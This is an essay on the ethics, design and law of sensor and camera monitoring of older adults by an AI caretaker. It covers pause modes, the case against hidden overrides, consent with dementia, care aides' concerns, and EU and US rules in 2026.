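Whenever a mother and child disagreed about a device, the child was the one in favour. Judging from the counts, six pairs disagreed about cameras. If mothers and children had been equally likely to be the one in favour, all six disagreements would have gone the same way only about three percent of the time. Chance could easily explain the smaller differences for the other two devices. The families all came from one meal delivery service, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere.

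Mothers and their children meant much the same thing by privacy. The mothers spoke of doing as they pleased and not feeling watched, and the children spoke of leading their lives without restriction. They disagreed about how much a device would affect privacy. One child, as a caregiver, wanted the monitoring but added, "if I were my mom, I would not." Explaining privacy to this person would change nothing, because they already understood the objection.

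Adult children have interests too. They lose sleep over false alarms, and they may be the ones who find a parent on the floor. They can reasonably refuse to be a contact or limit how often the caretaker may wake them, but they aren't entitled to choose the sensors in a parent's bedroom. A relative who wants a change should have to ask the resident, and the caretaker should not accept changes from the relative's phone.

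Some people in the study could not decide, including a daughter who said that "everyone has the right to fail" but that she would feel confused if she had to choose for her mother. Berridge and Wetle suggest letting people try a device and revisit the decision. A one-month trial could end automatically unless the resident renews it. The family would then have to persuade her to continue, whereas QuietCare's tenants had to ask for removal. But a resident who forgets to renew would lose a monitor she wanted.

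### A fall while the monitor is paused

A resident who pauses the monitor may fall before it starts again. How often this would happen depends mostly on how often she falls.

Suppose a woman pauses the monitor for two hours a day. If she is equally likely to fall at any hour, one fall in 12 will happen during a pause. That is one every 12 years if she falls once a year, or about one every 48 days if she falls every four days, like the residents in the Japanese facility. People may also pause the monitor to bathe or dress, when the risk is probably higher. If the risk triples during those two hours, 21 percent of falls will happen during a pause, up from 8 percent.

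If a pause ends automatically after an hour, the monitor will be running again within an hour of any fall during the pause, and after half an hour on average. It then has to recognise someone who is already on the floor, which a radar that detects posture may be able to do. If the detector responds only to impacts, it cannot do this, but the caretaker could look for ordinary movement after each pause. If it finds none, it could ask the resident whether she is all right, rather than asking every time and making her account for each pause.

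Refusing to offer a pause also reduces monitoring, because some people will get rid of the monitor. If every resident in a building paused it for two hours a day, the building would lose a twelfth of its monitored hours, the same as if one resident in 12 gave up the monitor altogether. Some of the tenants who gave up QuietCare might have kept it if they could have paused it, though nobody knows how many.

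A designer could try to keep some protection during the pause. In a reduced mode, the sensors keep running but store nothing and send an alert only if they detect an emergency. With a hidden override, the device does the same but indicates to the resident that it is off. The table gives estimated results for two hours of pausing a day, based on the accuracy of the Japanese depth camera after its update.

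| | Full pause | Reduced mode | Hidden override |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the resident is told | The sensors are off | The sensors detect only emergencies | The sensors are off |
| Falls detected during pauses, if she falls once a year | None | One every 18 years | One every 18 years |
| Falls detected during pauses, if she falls every four days | None | About five a year | About five a year |
| False alarms during pauses | None | About seven a year | About seven a year |

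The reduced mode looks worthwhile for the resident who falls every four days. But a woman who falls once a year would get about seven false alarms a year, during the hours when she wanted to be left alone, and only one useful alarm every 18 years on average. If she has paused the monitor because a lover is visiting, a call to her daughter could expose the relationship. The caretaker could ask her aloud before calling anyone, but her guest would then learn that something in the room was still sensing them.

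These estimates assume that the camera makes as many mistakes during pauses as at other times, but two people in a bed might well cause more mistakes.

Residents should be able to choose between a full pause and a reduced mode whenever they want less monitoring. The device should label the reduced mode "emergencies only", never "off". A call alarm can stay on during a full pause, though people in Cambridge seldom pressed theirs after a fall.

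### Hidden overrides and the case for protection

A resident would discover a hidden override the first time it sent help. With about seven false alarms a year, one of them would probably expose it within a few months, long before it detected a fall. Supporters of a hidden override overlook this when they argue that she can enjoy her privacy, never notice the sensors and one day get help she would otherwise have missed.

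She would then have reason to doubt all the other information the device gives her, including the record of who looked, which might be incomplete and which she could not check. The only controls she could rely on would be covering the lens or unplugging the device. For the woman who falls once a year, the override would detect about 0.06 extra falls a year, while the monitor would detect about 0.62 a year during the other 22 hours of the day. If she unplugged it for one year, she would lose as much protection as the override had added in 11 years.

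If her daughter approved the override, the daughter has deceived her too. Neighbours with the same device may also stop trusting their pause buttons, even if those buttons work.

An override that the resident knows about is easier to justify. Someone else may have pressed the pause button, such as a carer who is about to hurt her. An infection can leave an older person so confused that she pauses the monitor without knowing what it is. The resident may also want protection from her own later decisions, and ask in advance that the caretaker ignore a "no" if her speech is suddenly slurred.

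Keeping a camera secret from staff has sometimes protected residents. KFF Health News' *Why Cameras Are Popping Up in Eldercare Facilities* describes Jean Peters, whose mother had memory problems and unexplained bruises in a Minnesota assisted living facility. After complaints brought only excuses, Peters and her sisters put a camera on top of the refrigerator and saw an aide berate their mother and handle her roughly. They worried that the facility would evict their mother if the staff noticed the camera.

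The family kept the camera secret because of the staff, and the article does not report whether the mother knew about it. Minnesota has since allowed people to use a camera for 14 days without notifying the facility for reasons such as fear of retaliation, according to the Minnesota Department of Health's *Electronic Monitoring*. Hiding a camera from a possible abuser protects the resident's interests, but she loses her choice if it is also hidden from her.

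An override is therefore defensible if the resident has agreed to what triggers it and the caretaker tells her afterwards what it did. The trigger should not depend on the sensors she paused. It could be a smoke alarm or a visitor reporting that she doesn't answer the door. In most such cases, somebody should check on her in person, and the camera can stay off.

This leaves the risk that a resident will refuse every override, pause the monitor and die on the floor. A family will find this very hard to accept, but the same can happen to someone who leaves an alarm pendant on a chair, and few people would force her to wear it.

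### Consent when a resident has dementia

A resident with dementia may agree to a sensor and have no memory of it months later. Kadem and colleagues rate wearables as best suited to early dementia and room sensors as best suited to advanced dementia, because room sensors need no cooperation. That makes practical sense, but just as people lose the ability to object in words, it replaces a pendant they could push away with a device they cannot remove, such as a radar unit on the wall.

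Relatives and carers should therefore treat it as a possible refusal if the monitored person covers a device, unplugs it, avoids a room or becomes upset when the AI caretaker speaks. Pain or a change of carer could also explain her distress. To check, the family can silence the voice for a week and, if that doesn't help, remove the device for another week. If she calms down, then becomes upset again when the voice or device returns, they should treat that as a refusal. She will have weaker protection during the week or two of the test.

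A resident can write down her wishes for future monitoring while she is still able to decide. "A door sensor, but never a camera in my bedroom" gives her daughter more guidance than "keep me safe". She could also name who may see the data and who may not.

A person's earlier wishes about monitoring will sometimes conflict with how she behaves later. If she agreed to a camera and now keeps covering it, her present distress should count for more than her agreement, which she gave before she knew what living with a camera was like. The case is harder if she refused cameras and now doesn't notice them. She isn't suffering, but a camera can still expose her body without her consent. Her earlier refusal should stand unless she is in serious danger and less intrusive devices have failed.

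Someone else will eventually have to decide for the monitored person, and may misjudge what she values. Berridge and Wetle cite a study by Reamy and colleagues of 266 people with mild to moderate dementia and their carers. The carers consistently underestimated how important autonomy, control, family and not being a burden were to the person. They did the same with safety, so they were not simply overprotective. A daughter who decides on a monitor also has a stake in the decision, because the monitor gives her peace of mind.

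Illinois has a legal procedure for this, set out in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0494*, which covers cameras and audio recorders in residents' rooms in care facilities:

1. A physician determines that the resident cannot understand what the monitoring involves and what may follow from it.
2. The person who wants to consent for her asks her whether she wants it, with an employee of the facility present. That person has to explain the type of device, the conditions she can set, who may see the recordings and her right to refuse.
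3. If she declines in any way, including by a gesture, that person cannot consent for her.
4. If she does not object, the right to consent goes first to the person she has named to make her health care decisions, then to her legal representative, spouse, parent, adult child or sibling. A child or sibling needs the written agreement of the others.

The procedure gives weight to a refusal even if the resident cannot explain it. However, a guardian with full legal authority over her personal decisions can consent without asking her. The procedure also relies on one conversation. A resident who says nothing that day may start covering the camera a month later, so the family should ask again and keep watching how she reacts.

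The least intrusive device that will work depends on the danger. If a man walks out of the house at night, a sensor on the front door may be enough. If he falls when getting out of bed, a bed sensor could turn on a light. The family should use a camera only for a danger that simpler devices have failed to address. Starting with simpler devices means accepting weaker protection for a while. The family should also remove devices that are no longer useful, such as the door sensor once he can't walk.

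The case for an override is stronger for a resident with advanced dementia than for others, because she may not know that she needs help. She can still want the bedroom to herself, and a short pause in the reduced mode would respect that wish at fairly small risk if a carer knows she has started it.

### What professional caregivers want

A sensor in a resident's home also monitors the people who work there. For *We Are the Dirty Hands*, Green, Ruth and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 18 home aides and six nursing assistants from care facilities. They discussed an imagined system that combined home sensors with a voice assistant for the older adult and an app for the caregiver. The researchers asked participants for both benefits and harms, so the results show the range of concerns, not how common each one is. All 18 home aides were Pacific Islanders, and no older adults took part.

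Several aides wanted cameras for their own protection. They described clients who insulted, pinched or hit them, and families who did not believe it. But they also feared that a family or agency would watch a clip without knowing what led up to it. One aide said relatives already sent texts criticising how she handled their mother. She proposed a sign that would tell the caregiver when the family was watching.

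Other participants designed off switches, mute buttons and cameras that would turn off in whichever room the caregiver was in. One suggested installing dummy cameras so that clients would behave well without the caregiver being recorded. Like the hidden override, this would deceive the client, but in the opposite way, because she would believe she was on camera when she was not.

Many aides worried about their jobs. One asked, "Does [this system] take away my job?", and another expected that less work would "cut down our hours". They also expected to be blamed for equipment they did not understand. One aide who had worked in a facility was held responsible when water from a heated toilet she didn't know how to operate burned her client. A home aide who gets an alert about a client's health may have no nurse nearby to ask, so the AI caretaker should tell her who will handle the alert.

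Aides' interests sometimes conflict with those of residents. Aides proposed body cameras, ankle monitors and even a leash for clients. One thought it would be "a good thing" if the system caught a diabetic client secretly eating chocolate. The meal delivery client had a very similar fear, that a camera would catch her at the refrigerator.

The conflict is sharpest over who can turn off the camera. An aide who can turn it off whenever she enters the room can prevent it from recording abuse, but one who can't may spend whole shifts under observation. A reasonable compromise is to let the resident control the sensors and let the aide see whether they are on and who is watching. Green and colleagues also recommend letting caregivers add context to recordings, and aides should be able to do this before anyone acts on a clip. Fall detection that keeps no images would avoid part of the problem,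 but it would not give aides the evidence that some of them wanted.

### Law and payment in late 2026

In the European Union, an AI caretaker that infers falls or illness from sensor readings handles health data. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, allows a company to do this only on specific grounds, such as the monitored person's explicit consent, which she can withdraw. She can also demand a copy of her data. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activity, so it applies more clearly to the company that runs the caretaker than to a son who reads its reports.

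The EU's AI Act sets further duties according to risk. Since August 2026, companies have generally had to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI. The Act sets stricter requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including human oversight and monitoring after sale, but in mid-2026 the EU gave final approval to postponing them, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. They will apply from December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

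Whether a caretaker counts as high-risk depends on what it does. The listed uses include dispatching emergency services, so a system that itself decides to send an ambulance might qualify, while one that only rings a neighbour probably would not. A caretaker sold as a medical device may come under the later date. The delay was partly because technical standards were not ready. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

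American state laws deal mainly with cameras in care facilities. KFF Health News counted 18 states with such laws in 2025. Most require written consent from the resident and any roommates. Illinois already gives nursing home residents the right to a camera and will extend that right to assisted living and shared housing on 1 January 2027, according to Hinshaw's *Right to Electronic Monitoring Extended to Illinois Assisted and Shared Living Facilities* (2026).

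The Illinois law includes several of the controls described above. A resident can have the camera turned off at any time or withdraw consent. She can set conditions in advance, for example that it stays off while she bathes or when an intimate partner visits. The camera must be in plain sight, with a sign at the door of her room. The facility cannot view recordings without written consent from her or the person who consented for her. She must pay for the equipment. Anyone who obstructs it without permission, which could include an aide who covers the lens, commits a misdemeanour.

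The law applies only in care facilities, so it does not protect someone with a camera in her own house. It covers cameras and audio recorders but not radar or motion sensors. A camera that analyses images internally may not be covered either, because the definition refers to devices that record or broadcast.

These rights can also be hard to use. KFF Health News says it is probably impractical to expect residents or overstretched staff to keep switching cameras off. An AI caretaker could stop watching when asked aloud, which would be easier than reaching a plug. Levy, Kilgour and Berridge warn that cameras create new privacy risks for residents, roommates and care workers. Berridge told KFF Health News that supporters of these laws had cited "zero research" in support of them.

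In private homes, the rules may depend on who pays. *Medicaid Becomes the First Third-Party Payer to Cover Passive Remote Monitoring* (2018) draws on Berridge's interviews with 43 officials and other experts about Medicaid programmes in 15 states. Ten states covered location tracking for older adults, nine covered activity sensors and five covered cameras. Only three states could track how many people had any of these devices. One state required a special committee, consent or notification of rights for sensors, and one did so for cameras in bedrooms. States may have changed their policies since.

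Monitoring provided through Medicaid's home care programmes can also fall outside the camera laws. In *Minnesota Statutes* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2025), the consent rules for cameras in care facilities do not apply to monitoring that the state authorises as a home and community-based service. Other safeguards may apply, but a resident cannot assume that the rules for a camera her daughter buys also cover one that a public programme provides.

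Payment also affects what a resident can refuse. One state manager told Berridge that monitoring was "one way to save costs". Operators of small group homes had promoted bedroom cameras to replace an aide who looked in at night. A programme that offers a resident the camera should let her choose the aide's visits instead.
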